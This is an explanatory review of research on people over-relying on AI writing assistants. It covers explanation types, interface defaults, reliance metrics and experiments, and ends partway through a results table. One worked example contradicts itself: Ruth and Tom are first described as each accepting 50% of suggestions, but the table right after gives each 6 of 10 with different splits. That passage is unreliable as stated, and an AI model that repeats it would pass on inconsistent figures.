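# Over-reliance on AI explanations in collaborative writing, and how interface design shapes writers' judgements

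## AI explanations, writing assistants and over-reliance: the basic terms

AI writing assistants are interactive programs that complete sentences, rephrase paragraphs, correct grammar or draft whole documents on request. *Collage is the New Writing* (2024), an essay on these tools, covers every stage of writing from planning to editing, and includes ChatGPT even though its design presents it as a conversational partner. Many assistants now explain their suggestions. An explanation can help a writer tell a good suggestion from a bad one, but it can also make a bad suggestion easier to accept. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting AI output that a person should have rejected. Most of what they know about it comes from tasks with a right answer, such as diagnosis or fact-checking. Writing often has no right answer, and few experiments isolate how explanations affect people while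 they write.

### One sentence, two paraphrases

Suppose an office worker whose first language is Korean wants a week off. She drafts an email to her boss that reads "I want to get rest for one week in June." A paraphrasing tool gives her two grammatical versions to choose from. The upper one is "I would like to apply for leave for one week in June", with the note "More polite and more natural in professional email" beside it. The lower one is "Could I take a week off in June?" and has no note.

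The case is invented, but its details come from *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 15 people about the tools they use for English email. One participant worried that a boss might take "apply for leave" to mean quitting. Another had confused "ratio" with "proportion", which have the same Korean translation, and angered an academic adviser. Six of the 15 found paraphrases hard to accept because they could not judge the tone, and four were wary because they did not know the reasons behind a suggestion. The writers who most want an explanation may therefore be the least able to check it.

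The suggested text, its explanation and its presentation could each move the writer towards "apply for leave". The text sounds formal and fluent, and she might have chosen it without any explanation. The explanation contains two claims, about politeness and naturalness, that she cannot check using her own sense of the language. Presentation includes the position and order of the options, the default (what happens if she does nothing) and the effort needed to accept a suggestion. For example, the upper version may already be highlighted, so that pressing Enter accepts it.

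To separate these influences, an experimenter would change one at a time, by removing the note, moving it to the other paraphrase, or swapping the order of the paraphrases. If writers choose "apply for leave" only when it carries the note, their choice depends on the explanation, but if they choose the upper option whatever it contains, it depends on position. Everyday products combine these influences, so a count of accepted suggestions cannot show which one mattered.

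### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any information offered to support an AI output. A rationale is an explanation, in ordinary language, of why the writer should accept a suggestion. The table shows how the main kinds of explanation might look in the email case.

| Kind | Beside "apply for leave" | What the writer would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "More polite in professional email" | Whether the claim about tone is true |
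| Source | A dictionary entry with example sentences | Whether the examples fit an email to a boss |
| Confidence statement | "92%", or "probably the best option" | What the figure measures |
| Highlighted feature | The words "get rest" marked in her draft | Whether those words were the problem |
| Comparison of versions | Both paraphrases translated back into Korean | Whether the translation keeps the nuance |

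A rationale can be a single word. In announcing the Proofread feature for Google Docs, Google (2023) described a list of suggestions under headings such as conciseness, active voice and wording. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) describes a research system, Read, Revise, Repeat, that similarly sorts its suggestions by intent: fluency, coherence, clarity and style. Such a label states the aim of a change but gives no reason to think the change achieves it.

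*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes evidence from natural-language explanations and from numerical or verbal statements of certainty. The distinction also matters for writers because a source such as a dictionary entry exists independently of the tool, whereas a generated rationale comes from the same kind of system that produced the paraphrase and can be wrong for the same reasons.

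Confidence figures can be mistaken for measures of overall quality. *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows a percentage and a bar beside each paraphrase. The metric gives higher scores to paraphrases that keep the original meaning while using different words and structure. It doesn't measure politeness, so a high-scoring paraphrase could still be rude to a boss. Highlighting is also ambiguous, because it can justify an output in one tool and warn of uncertainty in another. Kim, Kim and colleagues propose marking the words in a draft that most affected the output, while some of the systems mentioned in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) highlight the parts of a text or of computer code where the model is most uncertain.

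These aids differ in verification cost, the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right. Both depend on the reader as much as on the aid. A native speaker can judge the note about politeness at a glance. Eight of the people Kim, Kim and colleagues interviewed looked for human-written sentences in dictionaries and similar sources, and seven said they had given up on getting a fully satisfactory result.

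### Kinds of interface

An inline suggestion is AI text that appears at the cursor and can be accepted with a single key. It leaves little room for an explanation, and accepting it may take less effort than typing the next word. In a chat, the writer asks for text in a separate window and copies over what seems useful. Explanations are easy to include there and often appear in the same paragraph as the suggestion.

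An itemised list presents proposed changes separately, possibly with a reason for each. The writer can review them one at a time, but the list may also end with an option to apply them all. Choosing that option accepts the weak changes along with the strong ones, and a writer who doubts one change has to do extra work to exclude it.

A rewrite button offers new versions of a passage the writer has selected. According to Microsoft's *Rewrite text with Copilot in Word*, the writer selects the text, chooses Auto Rewrite, looks at the options, then presses Replace or Insert below. Microsoft's *Elevate your content using Copilot in Word* adds that the writer moves between versions with arrows, so one version has to appear first, and can edit a version before accepting it. Replace removes the original wording from view, while Insert below keeps both the original and the new version. Neither page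 gives evidence that the order of the versions or the clicks required change what people accept.

An agent carries out a request by making a series of edits itself. In ordinary office software, agents and chat are becoming less distinct. Microsoft's *Edit content and rewrite* describes Copilot creating and reorganising content directly in a document, and Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft is retiring the separate Word agent by the end of December 2026 because Copilot Chat now does this work. When a tool writes directly into the file, the default is reversed, so a writer who does nothing keeps the change.

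Defaults also determine whether anyone sees an explanation. Google (2022) switched on its tone and style suggestions by default for the eligible business editions. A purple underline marked the text, and clicking it showed a brief description with the choice to accept or reject. Google paused the rollout that May. The tool that Kim, Le and colleagues built lists four paraphrases on the left and leaves the right-hand pane empty until the writer clicks one of five aids. This design is considerate, but it complicates research because the people who open an explanation are probably the ones who were already unsure. Comparing them with people who never clicked would confuse the effect of the explanation with the doubt that led them to open it.

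Cognitive forcing is a step that some interfaces add to make people think before they can see or accept AI advice. For example, a paraphrasing tool might hide its versions until the writer has noted what tone she wants. *Show me the evidence* distinguishes such steps, which push people to weigh the evidence for themselves, from explanations and confidence statements, which are meant to help people understand the system and how reliable it is.

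### Reliance where an answer is right or wrong

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that, by a stated standard, the person should have rejected. This is close to the usual research definition. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe over-reliance as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. Seven of the 15 people whom Kim, Kim and colleagues interviewed did not fully trust AI tools but kept using them. Someone short of time may accept a sentence they doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds user error and the wish to avoid responsibility as causes.

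Appropriate reliance means accepting sound AI output and rejecting flawed output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that researchers still measure it in several incompatible ways, but the core idea is that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A high share of good decisions does not show that they do this. Suppose an AI makes ten suggestions, eight sound and two flawed. A writer who accepts all ten decides correctly eight times but also accepts both flawed suggestions. A writer who rejects all ten avoids both errors but loses eight improvements, which is under-reliance. Sound and flawed suggestions have to be counted separately to show whether a writer can tell them apart.

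A false citation fits this scheme well. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The standard here is whether each cited case exists. That standard was there before the brief, it doesn't depend on the lawyers or the model, and anyone with access to court records can apply it.

### Reliance where no answer is correct

There is no such standard for the two versions of the leave request. One is more formal, the other warmer, and a sensible person could send either. An opinion essay is even harder to judge, since its author is supposed to decide what it says. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, point out that academic writing has no signal of correctness against which to score reliance as appropriate or excessive, and often no single recommendation to accept or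 reject. A student may take an idea from one reply and a phrase from another, then rework both. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that a writer can accept only part of a suggestion, such as by keeping the topic of an AI paragraph but rejecting its main claim. It is then unclear whether the writer relied on the AI.

Researchers have tried several ways to measure over-reliance in open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. One is to plant errors, which gives them a standard to measure against. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could open a window of prepared AI suggestions. Ten of these were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the study counted how many of the ten each person submitted. However, the instructions told participants that they could copy as many suggestions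 as they liked without penalty, so a copied item may reflect indifference as much as poor judgement. The method is also of little use for studying suggestions that are possible but dull, which are a more common problem in prose.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that over-reliance in open-ended work could mean relying on the model and failing to get the result one wanted. This definition works for the leave request, since the boss either understands it or does not. But the result can depend on luck, because the writer's choice counts as appropriate if the boss happens to read an ambiguous sentence correctly. The definition also takes the writer's goal as fixed, which is a poor assumption when the text is an opinion that the AI may have helped to form.

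Hossain and Nawmi describe types of reliance rather than scoring it. Their 20-item questionnaire, which they tested on 382 undergraduates, distinguishes strategic use, delegation of surface tasks, wholesale outsourcing and back-and-forth dialogue. The answers show how students report working with AI, but not whether they should have kept any given sentence.

The phrase "by a stated standard" is a more modest solution, since it means that anyone who alleges over-reliance has to say what the writer should have checked the text against. Teachers already seem to reason this way. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and found that they handed work to AI when something outside the model, such as a textbook or a marking rubric, defined a correct result and they could apply it themselves. Nine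 accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, which a plan has to meet. The study relies on what teachers said they did and covers delegation rather than AI explanations, but it suggests that usable standards for writing might come from an assignment brief, a house style, or a view that the writer recorded before opening the tool.

### When adoption becomes a concern

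Adoption is the incorporation of AI wording, structure, ideas or sentiment into a text, whether or not it does harm. The term comes from *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), which reserves "overreliance" for cases where someone has demonstrated harm. In the paper's experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry, each with an AI suggestion for one of two tasks. The researchers had vetted the suggestions for accuracy and provided no explanations with them. Adoption occurred by the researchers' measures of textual similarity, and 28 of the 47 writers expected that their answer would have been different without the suggestion.

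Welzel and Vincent name three situations in which adopting an AI suggestion is a worry even though nothing in the text is false. One is when the writer does not know they have adopted it. In their analytical task, participants had to say whether a character named Bob was wise or misguided to keep a twenty-year-old appointment. The AI suggestion called his hope "ultimately misguided", which is a fair reading. A participant who then argues that Bob was misguided may be unable to say whether the judgement came from the story or from the panel beside it.

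Adopting AI output can also defeat the purpose of a task. If a teacher sets the question about Bob to find out how a student reasons, even a good answer from an AI won't show that. The same problem can arise outside essays. In the study by Farooq and colleagues, several government-school teachers would not let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys, even though correctness was easy to check, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

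Finally, the text may misstate what its author thinks. A rewrite that turns "I have some doubts about the plan" into "I oppose the plan" is fluent but inaccurate. Writers can check the text against their own view, but that view can change. If a writer accepts the stronger sentence and comes to believe it, the text matches their view again, and they may see nothing to object to. Researchers call this an attitude shift when using the AI caused the difference in the opinions people report. To study it, they often instruct a model to favour one side of an issue, which makes it an "opinionated model", and compare its users with people who wrote without it or with a model that favoured the other side.

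## How researchers measure an AI's influence on a writer

Researchers cannot observe what a person would have written without the AI, so they rely on comparisons, such as one between writers who saw different suggestions. The choice of comparison limits what a study can show. Most studies that apply these methods to writing measure the influence of suggestions rather than explanations.

### The main designs

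Some researchers plant flaws in the AI's suggestions, as the study of paperclip uses did, and record which suggestions each writer accepts. In *Think Before You Accept*, for example, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave each student four sound and four flawed suggestions. This design measures over-reliance directly and would also suit a test of rationales. If adding a rationale raised acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions equally, it would have made writers more compliant but no better at judging suggestions.

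Deliberately flawed suggestions make a study less realistic, because a writer who has just seen three absurd ones will probably read the next more carefully than usual. The flaws also have to be clear enough for the researchers to agree on them, so invented references work better than a slightly wrong tone.

To study influence on opinions, researchers randomly assign each writer a model that favours one side of an issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any reliable difference between their essays comes from the model. The essays alone can't show whether writers changed their minds, because a writer may accept a sentence just to save time. Researchers therefore also survey writers' attitudes afterwards, as in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), where 1,506 people gave their opinion of social media. Comparing both groups with people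 who wrote without an opinionated model shows which side's model changed opinions.

People answer the survey minutes after finishing an essay, so some may try to sound consistent with what they have just written. Asking for their opinion before they write would show each person's starting view, but it could reveal what the study is about. The same design can test explanations if the experimenter randomises which side the AI's reasons favour.

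Keystroke logs record how a text was written. *CoAuthor* (2022) introduced a public dataset of stories and argumentative essays that people wrote with a language model's suggestions. Its logs contain 13 types of event, according to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), including insertions, deletions and requests for a suggestion. Researchers can replay a session and trace every character to the writer or the model. Davalos and Zhang (2026) did this in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* and found that 93% of the characters the model inserted survived into the final text. They point out that the writers may have accepted suggestions uncritically, or may have paused to consider short suggestions and sensibly accepted them. Logs show which suggestions stayed in the text, but not whether they were good enough to keep. They also attribute an idea to the writer if the writer read it in a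 suggestion and then typed it in other words.

Researchers can detect some of a writer's borrowing from an AI by measuring whether the finished text is more similar to the AI's suggestion than it would have been if the writer hadn't seen it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend comparing both sentences and paragraphs, and tracking similarity across the turns of a conversation, since an early suggestion may shape everything the writer does later.

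### Two writers who accept the same number of suggestions

The simplest measure is the share of suggestions a writer accepts, but it doesn't distinguish sound suggestions from flawed ones. Suppose Ruth and Tom each receive the same ten suggestions, five sound and five flawed. If Ruth accepts only the sound ones and Tom accepts only the flawed ones, both have an acceptance rate of 50%.

| | Ruth | Tom |
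|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All suggestions accepted | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Suppose two writers, Ruth and Tom, each accept 60% of an AI's suggestions. Ruth accepts every suggestion that improves her text and one that doesn't, while Tom's choices are no better than chance. Studies of AI advice often report an agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of a person's decisions that match the system's. This measure would be the same for Ruth and Tom. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and object that it can't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

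Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they respond. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of flawed items that a person catches and F the share of sound items that the person wrongly rejects. Sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart, is

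d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is zero. Proportions of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers add a half to each count and one to each total. Ruth rejected four of the five flawed suggestions and none of the sound ones. Her H is 4.5/6, or 0.75, her F is 0.5/6, or 0.08, and her d′ is about 2.1. Tom rejected two of each kind, so his H and F are equal and his d′ is zero.

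A second quantity, the criterion, describes how readily someone rejects anything at all:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is 0.35 for Ruth and 0.21 for Tom. Positive values mean a tendency to accept suggestions, so Ruth is slightly more lenient than Tom, although she makes far better decisions. On this account, writers over-rely on the AI when their criterion is too lenient for the stakes. Ten suggestions are too few to estimate either quantity well for a real person, so researchers would need to combine several tasks.

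Real data also suggest that people are poor at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, none of which involved writing. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and switched to a wrong answer 20% of the time if it was wrong.

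### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) take this separation further by examining how much each kind of error worsens decisions. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, since reliance can't be inferred from the final choice when the two agree. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best use of it.

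The comparison needs four scores. Suppose each sound suggestion is better than the writer's own wording, each flawed one is worse, and keeping the better version earns a point.

- The baseline is the better result of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. Either policy earns 5 points here.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. If the available information is enough to identify every flaw, it is 10 points, which requires accepting exactly half of the suggestions.
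- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. Someone who accepts six suggestions has to include at least one flawed one, so the most they can earn is 9 points.
- The person's own score is 9 points for Ruth and 5 for Tom.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's own score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which is 5 points here. Ruth and Tom have the same reliance loss, (10 − 9)/5 = 0.2, because both accept one suggestion too many. Ruth's discrimination loss is zero, while Tom's is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. Telling Tom to trust the AI less would address his reliance loss, which is the smaller of his two losses.

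In studies of writing, measuring how much worse the text gets has an advantage over counting errors, because a suggestion is often about as good as the original. Accepting such a suggestion then adds almost nothing to the measured loss, however often the writer does so.

Guo and colleagues used the method to re-examine an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, some of it with explanations. The explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than they should have, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Although the experiment did not involve writing, the result suggests that an explanation should help people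 identify the AI's mistakes rather than raise or lower their trust in general.

The method is hard to apply to writing because it assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, and that researchers know what their own answer was. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 experiments had people answer first and then see the advice. A writer often has no finished sentence to compare with the suggestion, and may combine the two. Researchers could have everyone write a full version first, but that would remove much of what makes an inline suggestion influential, and they would still have to decide how to score each sentence.

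### What similarity scores capture

Similarity measures need neither a correct answer nor a separate decision to accept. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical vocabularies. For example, if an AI suggests "Bob was loyal but misguided" and a participant writes "Bob was misguided to wait", the sentences share three of their seven distinct words (Bob, was, misguided), so J is 3/7, or about 0.43.

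Suppose the participant had written "Bob was not misguided" instead. That sentence shares the same three words with the suggestion, out of six distinct words in the two sentences combined, and scores 0.50. By this measure, it is closer to the suggestion than what the participant actually wrote, although it means the opposite of the suggestion. "His devotion was foolish" means much the same as the suggestion but shares only the word "was", out of eight distinct words, and scores 0.13.

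Researchers also measure the structural similarity of texts. Software reduces each word to its dictionary form and labels its part of speech, so that "waited" becomes the verb "wait". It then turns these labelled words into a weighted list for each text and calculates how closely the lists match. Despite the measure's name, the lists do not record the order of an argument's points.

Embedding-based similarity uses a language model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It is more likely to match "misguided" with "foolish", but it also gives high scores to any two texts on the same subject. For sentiment similarity, a program labels what each text expresses about its subject as positive, negative or neutral and checks whether the labels agree, so two texts can match without sharing a phrase.

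### An experiment with unseen suggestions

Welzel and Vincent used all four measures in their study of 47 people writing about an O. Henry story. Participants analysed Bob's decision to keep his appointment and rewrote the final scene from the viewpoint of Jimmy, the policeman who discovers that Bob, his old friend, is a wanted man. The researchers varied the order of the two tasks and which one came with an AI suggestion. The results concern suggested text, not explanations.

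The researchers also scored the unassisted texts against the suggestion for the same task, which the writers had never seen. On the embedding measure, these texts scored 0.642 out of a possible 1 because everyone was writing about the same story. Without this baseline, the 0.676 for assisted texts could look like heavy borrowing.

The table gives the average scores, followed by effect sizes, which express each difference between averages in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suggestion had no effect.

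| Similarity to the suggestion | Without AI | With AI | Effect size, both tasks | Effect size, analysis | Effect size, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.29 (p = 0.050) | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.33 (p = 0.029) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.26 (p = 0.086) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.44 (p = 0.004) | 0.95 | 0.70 |

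All four scores rose, and sentiment rose most reliably. The overall change in wording was small. If a text and a suggestion contain 200 different words between them, the Jaccard figures amount to about 22 shared words instead of 19. The effects on wording and structure came almost entirely from the analysis task. In the creative task, only the rise in sentiment similarity was statistically significant. (The overall effect sizes rest on differences within each person and the others on differences between people, so they are not directly comparable.)

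Participants, however, said they had used the suggestion in 37 of the 47 assisted tasks. Twenty-two of those were creative tasks, where the measures detected the least influence. Of the 37 accounts, 22 mentioned taking direction from the suggestion and only ten mentioned wording or paraphrase. A writer can take the events of a scene from a suggested outline without using any of its sentences, and word-based measures would detect little of that influence. The accounts also have limits. People may not know what influenced them, and one researcher sorted the accounts into themes while the other reviewed the result.

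The suggestions did not reliably save effort. Tasks took three to five minutes longer on average with suggestions, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants also reported slightly more effort in the creative task when they had suggestions.

### How far the result goes

Participants saw a complete answer in polished prose for the analysis task, but a five-step outline for the creative task. Complete answers may influence writers more than outlines do, or analysis may be easier to influence than fiction, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The scoring is also a problem, because a story is unlikely to resemble a list of headings even when its writer followed every one. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that task and format varied together and call for a study that varies them separately.

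Welzel and Vincent also tested several outcomes without choosing a primary one in advance. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the four overall tests, the corrected threshold is 0.0125, and only sentiment passes. For the eight tests on separate tasks, it is about 0.006, and only shared words and sentiment in the analysis task pass. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory, which is fair. The evidence is reasonably good that a complete answer made the analyses more like it in wording and tone, but weak for the other effects they tested.

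The scores also do not show harm, because nobody graded the texts or asked whether they expressed what the participants thought. A participant who found the AI's reading of Bob convincing, checked it against the story and adopted it would get a similar score to one who paraphrased the paragraph without thinking.

Welzel and Vincent later built an editor with a live similarity panel. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars at the side show how closely the draft matches it. Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud and writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One noticed a bar jump after pasting a passage, and another tried to lower the bars. A third concluded from the panel that there was room to rely on the AI more. The fourth was relieved that the structural score was lower than expected.

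The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it shows only that writers can notice such a display and react to it. Lowering the bars is also a doubtful goal, because a writer can reduce the word score by replacing "misguided" with "foolish", as in the sentences about Bob, and still keep the AI's judgement. Welzel and Vincent themselves warn against treating low similarity as good writing.

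### Limits common to the field

Researchers pay most participants to do short tasks online. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and many set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Someone paid to write about an O. Henry story will not have to defend the result to a teacher or an employer, so they have less reason to check an AI's suggestions. They may also have weaker opinions for the suggestions to change.

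A single session is a poor guide to long-term use. Regular users might learn where a tool goes wrong, or they might stop checking it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

Participants may also secretly use another AI. If a control group that is meant to write unaided consults ChatGPT, and its texts come to resemble the experimenter's suggestion, the baseline rises and the measured effect shrinks. Welzel and Vincent told participants not to use outside models, but after examining pasted text and completion times, they excluded seven of the original 54 for using outside tools. Participants who retyped an AI's answer could have gone undetected.

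Estimates of how often participants in online studies use AI vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a recruitment platform. They found AI help in 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in a survey with open-ended questions. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment platform, although they could not confirm individual cases.

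The two results are compatible, because the average across all online studies includes many that give people little reason to open a chatbot, and writing experiments give them more reason than most. Researchers may also miss the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that only 44 of the 100 respondents with relevant experience had noticed AI-written responses. The CoAuthor sessions also came from Mechanical Turk, but this doubt hardly affects them because they predate ChatGPT.

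Finally, participants may guess what a study is about and act accordingly, a problem that psychologists call demand characteristics. Participants who see a panel of AI suggestions beside an empty text box may think the researchers want them to use it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. This finding is reassuring, but it comes from survey experiments rather than writing sessions. The paper's own writing experiment ended by asking participants what they thought the study was about, so that the analysis could leave out anyone who had guessed correctly.

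## When an explanation helps people catch an error and when it makes them accept one

In experiments, adding explanations to AI advice has mostly not helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes. Designers added them partly for this purpose, hoping that users would become suspicious if the stated reasons made no sense. Some explanations do help, and researchers have a fair idea of what those have in common. The evidence concerns explanations attached to an AI's answer, and nearly all of it comes from question answering and decisions rather than writing.

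### More agreement, right or wrong

In early studies, people became more accurate at tasks such as diagnosing patients and spotting fake hotel reviews when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues questioned these results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), because when an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. In one study of hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

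Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Across their studies, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument that the researchers prepared with help from a test-preparation book. They wrote an argument for every option, so wrong recommendations also came with supporting arguments.

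Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to accuracy overall. On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% with highlighted words supporting the AI's answer. But on beer reviews and law-school questions, participants who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, reasons improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors on that task unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

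Few people used the explanations as their designers had hoped. Of 409 participants who gave accounts of how they had worked with the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 described using them to skim the text faster.

The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that people who doubt an answer still have to find a better one, as does a writer who distrusts a suggested sentence.

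### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's advice is worth the effort. Some other researchers had concluded that people defer to explained advice almost automatically. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They think the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested did not, because most people can judge a review without help, and following an argument about a law-school question takes about as much thought as answering it.

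A simple rule captures the core of the idea. It is a simplification, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not state it in this form. A person checks an answer if

p × L > C

where p is the chance, in that person's mind, that the AI is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C is the verification cost. Take a believed chance of 0.2 and a loss of 10, which make the expected loss from accepting the answer 2. If checking costs 3, the person accepts the answer unchecked. If a link to the right page cuts the cost to 1, the person checks. Now add a fluent explanation that lowers the believed chance of error to 0.05. The expected loss falls to 0.5, which is less than 1, and the person stops checking again. The answer is no more likely to be right than it was before.

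An explanation can therefore encourage people to check by reducing the effort required, while also discouraging them by making an error seem less likely. If the explanation in the example also halved the effort of checking, from 1 to 0.5, it would reduce checking whenever it brought the believed chance of error below 0.05.

The rule also shows that accepting an unchecked answer can be sensible. At a cost of 3, checking every answer would cost more on average than the errors do. Someone who accepts answers unchecked still over-relies on the AI each time a wrong one gets through, but making answers easier to check would help much more than telling that person to be vigilant.

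Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. In most of the conditions with an explanation, a highlighted path showed the route from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they found |
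|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Size of the maze, and whether people saw the path | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 (340, half of them from study 1) | A highlighted path, or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was higher with the path in words, which was no better than no explanation |
| 3 (286, of whom 31 were new) | How obvious the AI's error was | Over-reliance averaged 0% among the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
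| 4 (114 people) | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 (76 people) | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for one in words |

The results mostly fit the account. Studies 2 and 3 changed the effort of checking and study 4 changed the loss from a mistake, and over-reliance moved in the expected direction each time. The researchers wrongly predicted that the path would already help in medium-sized mazes. They also expected the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes to depend on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding thought, but found no sign that it did. Cau and Spano (2025) did find such a difference in another decision task. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance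 among people low in need for cognition but increased it among people high in it.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations. Finding a route through a 50 by 50 grid is slow, but following a drawn route is quick, and a valid route always leads to the correct exit. A highlighted path is therefore close to a proof. Most reasons in ordinary language are not, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not give such ideal explanations, and leave open whether their results extend to generative tasks.

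### Explanations and sources from a language model

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants' comments suggested that explanations, contradictions within those explanations, and sources affected their reliance.

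The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right half the time. The response contained either a bare answer or an answer with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, or both. ChatGPT had generated the paragraphs, and the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

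| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
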